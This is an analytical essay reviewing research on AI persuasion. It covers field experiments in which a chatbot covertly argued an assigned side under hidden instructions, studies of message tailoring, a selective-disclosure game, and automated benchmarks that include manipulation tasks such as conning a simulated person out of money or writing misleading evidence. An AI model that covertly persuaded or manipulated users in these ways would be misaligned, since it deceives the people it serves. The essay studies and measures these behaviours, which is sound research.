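A short calculation shows how much this matters. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the campaign affected only the people who heard it do so, its effect on them was

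0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This doubles the estimate, but it is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. More exposure to the arguments didn't clearly increase persuasion. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

Each argument was also short. The sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A user can easily skim past a remark about basic income in the middle of a question about rent, and has no reason to think about it afterwards.

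A pilot on the same platform suggests that attention matters more than secrecy. The chatbot's agenda was just as secret, but this time the researchers paid all participants to discuss the subject, which was social media. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. This group's views moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of people who got a balanced account.

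Secrecy may still make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when the chatbot labelled it as sponsored, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent. A persuader that has to avoid suspicion can't argue forcefully. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people easily recognised that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, but it still changed their minds.

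The timing of the surveys also exaggerates the gap. People answered immediately after the open conversation, but they might have read a hidden argument weeks before answering. In the social media pilot, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 in three weeks and to 0.03 by nine weeks. If the open conversation's effect had faded at the same rate, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.21 after three weeks. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey four weeks later because the hidden arguments had so small an effect, so we don't know how long the open conversation's effect lasted.

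### Two readings of the gap

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people are paid to talk with a model probably overstate the danger to democracy. Such experiments measure how far a conversation moves people, but people rarely have these conversations unprompted. The researchers cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

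A less persuasive message can shift average opinion more if it reaches more people. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that moves each user by 13 points but reaches 1 voter in 100 would shift the average voter by 0.13 points, less than the 0.25 points from a leaflet that moves each reader by half a point but reaches half the voters.

A company would also risk losing customers. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study.

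Alternatively, the field experiment may have tested only a limited form of persuasion. Its chatbot could add only a sentence or two, and the researchers had not trained the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. However, the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed views and paid participants to keep chatting, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

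More importantly, many persuaders, such as charities and political campaigns, can openly invite people to talk to their chatbots, and the effect on those who accept may be closer to 12 points than to 1. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter this way costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

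*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if models were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, their influence should be visible in the world by now, and it finds no evidence of this. That is evidence against very large effects, but weaker evidence against small ones, because an election has no control group and a one-point shift couldn't be distinguished from the effects of everything else that moves voters.

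Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that models beat professionals outside the laboratory, but uses a broader idea of persuasion that includes building relationships and capturing attention. A 14-minute chat between strangers tests neither, and a chatbot that may mention its cause only in passing has little chance to do either.

An experiment between these two designs would give people free access to an openly persuasive chatbot without paying them to use it. The researchers would count how many people started a conversation and how long they stayed, then survey everyone months later, including those who never opened it. They would need a very large sample, because if 5% of people used the chatbot and it moved them by 12 points, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.6 points, even before any of the effect faded.

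## Does fitting the message to the audience help, and can models do it?

Charities, advertisers and political campaigns have long tried to fit their messages to particular audiences. A language model can write a separate message for every reader in seconds, so it could do this far more cheaply than a human copywriter. Experiments on such tailoring often merge three separate questions:

- Does a tailored message move its reader further than a generic one would?
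- Does it move its intended reader further than it moves somebody else?
- Can the model find out what the reader knows and wants?

### Matched and mismatched messages

Suppose a campaign for free buses writes message A for commuters, about the cost of getting to work, and message B for pensioners, about visiting friends. Researchers show each message to some commuters and some pensioners and measure how many points it adds to their support.

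| | Commuters | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|
| Message A, for commuters | 6 | 3 |
| Message B, for pensioners | 3 | 5 |

When the message matches the reader, the average shift is (6 + 5) / 2, or 5.5 points. When it doesn't, the average is 3 points. The effect of matching is therefore 2.5 points.

The calculation needs all four numbers. Researchers who tested only message A would find that it moved commuters 3 points further than pensioners, but commuters might be easier to persuade in general. If they tested both messages on commuters alone, message A would again have an effect 3 points larger, perhaps because it was better written. Averaging over both groups and both messages cancels out these differences.

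A clear matching effect doesn't show that tailoring is worth the trouble. If a generic message about free buses moved both groups by 6 points, the campaign would do better to send that to everyone. A matching effect can also arise because mismatched messages put people off, even if matched ones aren't especially good. A complete experiment therefore needs matched, mismatched and generic messages.

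### A weekend in Rome

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants. In the earliest, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as outgoing and reserved people, and participants said which ad was more effective. They tended to choose ads that matched their own openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but not their agreeableness. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that political ads worked better when they matched the reader's personality.

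Only the last of the seven studies included generic ads. In it, ChatGPT wrote ads for each of 297 people, based on the trait on which that person was furthest from average. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one. They were also willing to spend $117 more, on a scale that ran up to $2,000. For Nike trainers, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

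This study didn't show anyone an ad written for somebody else, so we can't tell whether the fit between ad and reader caused the difference. In the examples Matz and colleagues publish, the generic Rome ad has about 70 words and the three personalised ones have between 95 and 120. Perhaps anyone would have liked the longer ads better.

Most of the seven studies also measured what people thought of the message, not whether it changed their minds. When each participant saw only one version of an ad or speech, matching it to the audience raised its rating but had no clear effect on how much people said they would pay or donate.

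### When the generic message does as well

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included all three kinds of message. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote each reader a message of about 200 words arguing for a position on one of four issues. The message used up to nine of the reader's own facts, the same number of incorrect ones, or none. A control group read no message.

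The table shows how many points each kind of message added to people's support, compared with the control group. The bottom row is an average that gives more weight to the more precise results.

| | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
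| **All four issues** | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Overall, matched messages did 1.7 points better than mismatched ones and 1.4 points worse than generic ones, but chance could explain either difference. The results were clearer for NATO, where matched messages did almost 5 points better than mismatched ones, but generic messages did better than both. Without the generic messages for comparison, tailoring would have appeared to work.

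Knowing more about the reader didn't help either. Messages based on nine facts were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that a tailored message did about as well as a generic one, in experiments large enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points. The experiments involved 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on the role of teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn conversation, or a "motivational interview", which invites people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points.

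The interviews were tailored most closely to the individual, because participants supplied the content. They were often the least persuasive, and they had no clear effect when the topic was immigration.

### What the 64.4% is a percentage of

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

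Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who did not receive these facts. It shows the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent, adjusted for the participant's initial position.

| | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
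|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Salvi and colleagues also express the top result as a win rate of 64.4%. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of the people it debated. Imagine pairing each person who debated GPT-4 with a similar person who debated a human, and leaving out the pairs in which both opponents were equally persuasive. GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the remaining pairs. The figure follows from the odds:

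1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

For example, if 40 of 100 pairs were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39 and the human about 21. The same formula gives GPT-4 without personal data a win rate of 55%, which is not clearly different from 50%.

GPT-4 clearly beat humans when it had personal data and didn't clearly beat them without it, but this doesn't show that the data made the difference, because each result compares GPT-4 with humans rather than one version of GPT-4 with the other. When the two versions are compared directly, the odds are 48.7% higher with personal data, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that value to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07. They now write that the comparison can't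 establish an extra advantage from personalisation.

The data may still have helped. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It also had no condition in which GPT-4 received somebody else's data.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

After the correction, the experiments' results differ less than their headline findings suggest. The table compares tailored messages with generic ones from the same model.

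| | What the model knew | Format | Tailored against generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Short ad | Better for Rome, unclear for trainers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | 200-word message | 1.4 points worse, possibly chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political facts | Single message | About the same |
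| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Ten-minute debate | Odds 48.7% higher, possibly chance |

One explanation is that personality is more useful to a persuader than demographic facts, as Teeny and Matz argued in a letter about the experiment with 8,587 people. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) objected that facts such as party and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain these facts but rarely know a voter's personality. They agreed, however, that GPT-4 had personalised its messages only slightly. Readers of tailored messages were just 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would suit someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

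The products may also affect how much tailoring helps. A copywriter can sell a weekend in Rome to one person for its nightlife and to another for its museums, but has less to choose from with a pair of trainers. Many political issues may be like the trainers, with one or two arguments that work best on nearly everyone.

Conversation could also help, because a persuader can bring up a personal fact when it becomes relevant instead of fitting it into a fixed text. The evidence is mixed. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating model that personalised its arguments did worse than single written arguments. A version that combined personalisation with statistics did better, but that doesn't show which of the two helped. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with about 77,000 participants, found only a small effect of personalisation.

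Finally, people can like a message without being persuaded by it. The clearest gains from tailoring appear in ratings of ads and statements about spending. These gains shrink or disappear in the larger experiments that measured opinions before and after a message or compared them with those of a control group.

### Guessing who will agree

A model can only tailor a message well if it has a fair idea of what the reader believes. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can infer those beliefs, using old debates from a website where voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading. For 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, models received a description of the voter and predicted "Pro", "Con" or "Tie".

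| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Crowd workers | 39.3% | 39.9% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |

GPT-4 and the crowd workers also read the debate for the predictions in the right-hand column. Rescala and colleagues conclude that models are about as good as people at judging which arguments will appeal to whom.

The scores don't quite show that, because a voter who supports capital punishment before a debate may well support it afterwards, whatever the debaters wrote. Someone could do well in the right-hand column by guessing the voter's original opinion and ignoring the arguments. Reading the debate improved GPT-4's accuracy by less than 2 points, within the margin of error. A better test would reveal the voter's original opinion and ask whether the debate changed it.

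The voters' traits contained more information than GPT-4 used. XGBoost, an ordinary statistical learning program, predicted the original opinions with 55% or 58% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). But Rescala and colleagues had trained XGBoost, and not GPT-4, on other votes from the same site, separately for each issue, so XGBoost could also learn which side was more popular there.

### A game of selective disclosure

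In real life, a persuader can ask the audience questions. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game called MindGames to test whether models ask the right questions and use the answers. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people believe and want. Most tests of it use questions about characters in a story, whereas MindGames requires the player to change somebody's choice.

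The persuader wants the other player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The persuader may not lie, but can choose which facts to mention.

A smaller version with three bakeries shows why this is hard. Dana adds a point for fresh bread or a short queue, subtracts one for a long queue, and counts anything she doesn't know as zero. Her friend wants her to choose bakery A.

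| | Dana's score at first | After two well-chosen facts | After all four missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery A | 0 | 1 (short queue) | 1 |
| Bakery B | 0 | 0 | 2 (fresh bread, short queue) |
| Bakery C | 1 (fresh bread) | 0 (long queue) | 0 |

Dana initially prefers C. She switches to A if her friend mentions the queues at A and C, but chooses B if her friend tells her everything. If her friend only praises A, then A and C tie and Dana stays with C.

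The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in one version of the game, but had to ask in the other. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal with the highest score, so flattery and emotional appeals had no effect. A persuader who revealed facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, succeeded in 78% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and wishes, compared with 22% for 124 human players. When this information was hidden, people succeeded 29% of the time and beat the model by 11 percentage points. The model could plan well with information about the target but was poor at obtaining it.

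### The same game with people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a newer OpenAI model from 2025. They then replaced the program with human targets. Some of these people acted on preferences the researchers assigned them, and others acted on their own preferences.

| Target | o3, information shown | People, information shown | o3, information hidden | People, information hidden |
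|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

o3 failed almost completely against the program when it had to ask, but against people it did at least as well as the human persuaders. Its leads over them in the hidden games could have been due to chance.

o3 didn't achieve this by asking better questions. In the hidden games, it asked the program an average of 4.7 questions per game, but asked people with their own preferences only 0.6. It gave those people about five facts each, roughly twice as many as the human persuaders did. Across the shown and hidden games with people's own preferences, o3 persuaded 66% of its targets, but Moore and colleagues calculated that the same facts would have persuaded the program only 12% of the time.

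People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. They volunteered what they wanted, so the persuader had less need to ask. When two proposals tied, the program always kept its original choice, whereas a person might switch as a favour to the persuader. People with their own preferences could also change their minds about what mattered. Gullibility doesn't explain the result, because people with assigned preferences almost never picked a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice.

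When the same information was hidden, o3 managed only 43%. The gap between that and the 94% is weaker evidence that knowing the audience helps than it looks, because the 94% comes from just 18 games. The researchers had discarded more than half of all the games in that experiment because the target's initial choice didn't fit the preferences the target had stated in a survey. With looser rules for discarding games, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

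The test may also have understated o3's abilities, because the program's replies were scripted and a model used to cooperative conversation might handle them badly for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. It is safer to conclude that persuading people in this game didn't require the careful questioning that persuading the program did, so a high persuasion score is weak evidence that a model has understood its audience.

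### Fishing trips and grandchildren

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) examined what models infer about people from age and gender alone by having GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1, all from 2024, write short messages about energy policy. The main test used 1,320 messages, some supporting fossil fuels and others clean energy, written for men and women in four age groups.

The models chose different words for different readers. GPT-4o used "trailblazer", "patriot" and "innovator" more often in messages to men, and "comfort", "warm" and "beloved" more often in messages to women. In a smaller test of 48 messages, all three models used more words expressing warmth when writing to people over 65.

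Islam also scored how certain each message sounded:

certainty = (certain words − hedging words) / (certain words + hedging words).

The score runs from −1, when all the counted words are hedges, to 1, when none are. In all three models, messages to men scored 0.12 to 0.14 higher on average than messages to women. But the word lists are crude. They count "can" as a hedge even in "Together, we can power our homes", and "shall" as certain even in "Shall we?" Islam also didn't show the messages to readers, so the audit measured differences in wording but not in persuasive effect.

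Tailoring becomes stereotyping when the writer assumes that an individual has the traits common in their group. Mistral generated a message telling an older man that clean energy would save him cash for fishing trips, and another telling an older woman that her grandchildren would thank her, although the instructions mentioned neither fishing nor grandchildren. Such guesses will please some readers, but a woman without grandchildren will learn only that the sender made assumptions about her.

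Wrong guesses can also make a message less persuasive. Suppose a message about tradition moves people who value tradition by 6 points and everyone else by 1, while a generic message moves everyone by 4. If a share *q* of pensioners value tradition, sending them all the tradition message produces an average shift of

6*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*).

If 70% of pensioners value tradition, the tailored message moves pensioners by 4.5 points on average, compared with 4 for the generic message. If only 50% do, the tailored message averages 3.5 points and is less effective than the generic one. Tailoring therefore helps only when more than 60% of pensioners value tradition, and they may value it more than other people do without reaching that share. If the tailored message annoyed the other pensioners and moved them by −2 points, at least 75% would have to value tradition for it to match the generic message.

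Hackenburg and Margetts suggest this is one reason GPT-4's tailored messages didn't beat its generic ones. The model may reduce a varied group to its most typical opinion, or get that opinion wrong. With accurate knowledge of each person, a campaign could send the tradition message only to those who value tradition and gain the full 6 points from them.

### Relevant reasons, tone and flattery

Tailoring can change which reasons a message gives, how it expresses them, or how it makes the reader feel. ChatGPT's ads for Rome do all three. The ad for extraverts mentions nightlife and meeting locals, which are real features of the city and good reasons for a sociable person to go. The ad for disorganised people breezily dismisses schedules with a rhetorical question, which is mostly a change of tone. It also includes the line "you are the free-spirited pearl", which flatters the reader without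 giving a reason to visit Rome.

The distinction is harder to see in an argument. ChatGPT also wrote two speeches on climate change, one for people who care most about fairness and one for people who care most about loyalty. The fairness speech points out that climate change hits poor communities hardest, which is a separate reason for action. But both speeches also claim, in nearly the same words, that acting would set an example for others. The two versions of this claim differ only in whether the example shows fairness or loyalty.

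A useful check is to imagine the persuader explaining the choice. Admitting "I mentioned the queue because you hate queuing" wouldn't weaken the point, but admitting "I called you a free spirit because that works on disorganised people" would spoil the compliment. Matz and colleagues tried something similar by telling some participants that an AI had written the iPhone ads to suit different personalities. This had no detectable effect on their preference for matching ads, so openness about tailoring doesn't necessarily remove its appeal.

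Two of the experiments provide weak evidence that the choice of reasons matters more than the wording. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages presented largely the same arguments in different ways, and they were about equally persuasive. The estimated benefit of tailoring was larger in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. GPT-4's style there was much the same with and without personal data, and the researchers suspect that it used the data to choose which issues to raise. But a one-sentence summary can miss differences in the supporting reasons, and the benefit in the debates may be due to chance.

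Researchers could test whether the reason or the style makes a tailored message persuasive by varying them separately. Each reader would get a reason that matters either to them or to somebody else, written in a style that suits either them or somebody else. If only the style made a difference, the model would be changing minds without giving anyone a better reason.

Relevant reasons can still mislead. Dana's friend told her only true things about the queues she dislikes, but she ended up at bakery A when she would have liked B best.

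## Do automated persuasion tests measure the same thing?

Hackenburg and colleagues held almost 19,000 conversations with paid participants to compare a few models with human persuaders. Developers can rarely afford a study that size for every new model, and they can't test a model's skill at fraud by letting it defraud real people. Many therefore use automated tests, in which software replaces the people. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts 30 such methods in 27 papers, and notes that they are faster and cheaper than human studies and avoid their ethical limits.

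### Three substitutes for a person

One substitute is a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the listener. In OpenAI's game MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and the persuadee has $100. The score is the average amount the persuadee donates within ten turns. In a related game, MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to get the persuadee to say a secret codeword. It wins if the persuadee says the word first and then can't guess that it was the codeword.

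MakeMeSay shows how broadly developers use the word "persuasion". If the codeword is "flour", the model could ask how to bake bread and wait for the persuadee to say it. That takes skill at steering a conversation, but the persuadee doesn't have to change its mind.

Another substitute is the model judge, as in the test that compares a model's justification of an argument with one by GPT-4.

The third substitute is a trained scorer, a smaller model trained on people's choices between pairs of texts. The tested model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, and the scorer predicts how people would compare the new version with the original. The scorer may also have learned people's biases, such as a preference for longer texts.

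### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a shared setup and ran them all on the same fifteen models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model from 2024, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. GPT-4o was the only model judge, and GPT-4.1 mini played every simulated persuadee. In three of the original tests, each model had to persuade a copy of itself, so an easily persuaded model could look like a good persuader. Using the same persuadee for every model removes that problem.

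| Test | The model's task | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | | |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Persuadee's questionnaire |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a debatable claim | Persuadee's rating |
| Benign Request | Get a reluctant persuadee to agree to something harmless | Model judge |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge |
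| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Trained scorer |
| **Manipulation** | | |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Persuadee's answer |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | The other two debaters' answers |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Amount donated |
| MakeMeSay | Elicit a codeword unnoticed | Codeword detector and model judge |

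The tests ranked the fifteen models very differently. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The average Spearman rank correlation between two tests was only 0.25, which corresponds to a typical difference of about five places between a model's ranks on the two tests. Random rankings would typically differ by about six places.

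Among the ten mostly small models the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation was 0.35, and most tests at least placed the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, which also included Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, the average correlation was 0.00. Safety rules mainly concern frontier models, so the choice of test could determine which of them looks most dangerous.

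Five models are too few for a precise estimate, though. GPT-4.1 mini may also be too easy to persuade. If every strong persuader succeeds with it, the test can't show which is strongest.

### Could the disagreement be noise?

A test that ranks models differently each time can't consistently agree with any other test. To check, Dementaviciute and colleagues repeatedly split each test's items into two random halves and compared the models' scores on the two. After adjusting for each half being shorter than the full test, the correlation between halves was at least 0.82 for eight of the nine tests. It was only 0.74 for Mislead Debate, partly because the researchers had limited the length of its messages. They left that test out of most of their analysis, and the average of 0.25 is for the other eight; with all nine, it is 0.24.

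They also estimated how well the tests would agree if there were no noise:

corrected correlation = ρ / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two tests' reliabilities. If both are 0.9, for example, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.25/0.9, or 0.28. For the real tests, the correction raised the average only from 0.25 to 0.29.

Changing the judge or the persuadee altered the rankings somewhat, but not enough to explain the disagreement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the judge, two of the three tests with a model judge gave almost the same ranking, and the third correlated with its original ranking at 0.73. When Claude was the persuadee in two tests, their rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83.

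A test's average score can be reliable even when its parts disagree. Reduce Meat uses two simulated people, one easier to persuade than the other. The models' rankings with the two had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did better with one tended to do slightly worse with the other.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, at 0.56 on average. The three reliable manipulation tests showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rational persuasion tests (0.06). Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study, in which six models' rankings across six manipulation tasks had an average correlation of 0.055.

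The evidence for this division is weak. The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, such as by topic, by length of conversation and by what the persuadee stood to lose. Random groups of the same sizes would produce a gap as large as the one between rational persuasion and manipulation only 3.6% of the time. But with 18 attempts, at least one grouping is quite likely to look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the figure to 39%, and none of the other groupings remained significant either.

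The label "rational" also describes only the goal of the task. The instructions for Benign Request list 15 manipulative strategies the model can use, and none of the five tests checks whether the model reasons well. A model could raise its score on Subjective Opinion by flattering the persuadee.

Some of the agreement among the rational tests comes from general capability. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured this with a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions. Rankings on Subjective Opinion correlated with capability at 0.90, more closely than with any other persuasion test. Rankings on Reduce Meat correlated with capability at 0.63. If the two tests had nothing in common except capability, their correlation with each other would be about

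0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57.

The actual figure was 0.56. The two tests therefore show no sign of a shared persuasive skill beyond what makes a model good at other tasks. Controlling for capability in all eight rankings lowered their average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

More capable models didn't do better on every test. Capability was almost uncorrelated with success at MakeMePay (−0.04) and negatively correlated with success at False Claim (−0.57).

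### Able but unwilling

The negative correlation doesn't mean that capable models are bad at misleading people, because the more capable models more often declined to try. In False Claim, each model was asked to write 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time, while EXAONE 4.0.1, a South Korean model from 2025, declined 12% of the time.

Declining doesn't always look like a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If its corrections never convinced the persuadee of the falsehood, its overall success rate would be about

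0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33.

A model with the median success rate that never declined would score 0.63, almost twice as much, despite being much less convincing.

When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, the ranking changed completely. Its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38, and the models that most often declined to support false claims now appeared to be the most persuasive. This comparison may overstate their persuasiveness, because a model that declines to defend the most obvious falsehoods is scored only on those that are easier to defend.

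Outright refusals had a similar effect on other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, refused almost every game of MakeMePay. Excluding refusals and empty replies, instead of scoring them as zero, raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. This is still low, but the remaining replies include indirect refusals such as GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections.

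A persuasion score therefore combines ability with willingness. Two models can get the same score for opposite reasons, as in this invented example:

| | Share of requests it attempts | Success when it tries | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Someone who found a way around Model A's refusals would have a very effective liar, whereas Model B is already trying and mostly failing.

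All nine tests tell the model to persuade, so they also don't measure how often it would try to persuade or manipulate somebody without being asked.

### Persuadees with a past

Many automated tests simulate the person being persuaded with little more than an opinion and an instruction to discuss it. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue that people with the same opinion may need different reasons to change it. In their example, two people both think camping is exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first person, but it wouldn't address the second person's complaint.

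Their benchmark has 1,000 simulated people, five for each of 200 topics with good factual evidence. AI agents wrote and reviewed a background for each person, drawing on psychological theories of personality and attitudes. Each background describes the person's circumstances, relevant experiences, concerns and trusted sources, and explains how these support their view. The persuader doesn't see it and has to work out the person's reasons from the conversation.

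One of these people, Fiona, believes that Britain's Home Office reported spending £60 million on asylum support, when the figure was £4 billion. Handling money for a walking group taught her to separate money actually received from example contributions, so she asks whether the £4 billion came from the accounts or from multiplying an estimated amount per taxpayer by the number of taxpayers. When the persuader explains that it is a reported figure, she changes her mind.

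Zhuang and colleagues tested three methods of persuasion, with a DeepSeek model writing all the persuader's messages. The most successful method estimates the persuadee's opinion and main question before each message, then updates the estimate after each reply. The table shows how often this method succeeded on this benchmark and on three older ones. Each row uses a different model to play the persuadee and judge the result.

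| Persuadee and judge | CToMPersu | DailyPersuasion | INSPIRED | A Thousand Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 89% | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 89% | 82% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 81% | 86% | 88% | 10% |

The new benchmark, A Thousand Faces, is clearly harder, but the backgrounds may not be the main reason. Its instructions tell the simulated people to examine challenges using their strongest existing reasons, while those for CToMPersu and DailyPersuasion only allow them to resist. The goals differ too. On INSPIRED, the persuader has to get someone to agree to watch a film trailer. On A Thousand Faces, the persuader has to correct a mistaken belief and, for some topics, get the person to promise to correct it in front of others.

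The new benchmark also defines success more strictly. The persuadee must explicitly and unconditionally accept the whole target claim. In one conversation, a persuadee named Arlene agrees to mention that the news channel CNBC denies publishing a headline, and ends with "We're good, then". She still thinks CNBC might have published it earlier, so the judge records a rejection. A more lenient judge might have counted this as a success.

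To find out how much the backgrounds matter, researchers would need to vary them while keeping the instructions, goals and judging rule the same. Zhuang and colleagues compared full backgrounds with short ones, but they measured how the simulated people argued, not how often they gave in. Those with full backgrounds used about four personal reasons per conversation to assess the persuader's arguments, compared with two for those with short backgrounds.

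### Is a harder persuadee more like a person?

The low success rates on A Thousand Faces don't show that its simulated people are realistic. A program that always answered "no" would be impossible to persuade, but it wouldn't behave like a real person.

Only three computer science students checked the benchmark, reading 400 conversations without knowing which benchmark each came from. They rated how recognisable the characters' personal reasons were on a scale from 1 to 7, and A Thousand Faces scored 6.6, compared with 5.9 for CToMPersu. These scores suggest that a reader finds the characters believable, but don't show that a real person with Fiona's background would change her mind when Fiona does.

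The simulated people also don't behave consistently when different models play them. Zhuang and colleagues had three models answer the same message as the same person, with the same conversation so far. Two of them, DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano, agreed 89.4% of the time on whether the person fully accepted the claim. But acceptance was so rare that chance alone would produce 88.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

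(0.894 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.05,

or 0.06 with unrounded figures. Which people give in thus depends heavily on the model that plays them. Even when the same model answered twice, kappa was no higher than 0.40.

A stronger check compares how models and real people respond to the same argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses 3,016 pairs of replies from Change My View. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply changed their view. They agreed with the real posters only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-5.5, the best of the eight. Real posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models more often favored replies that stayed close to the original post.

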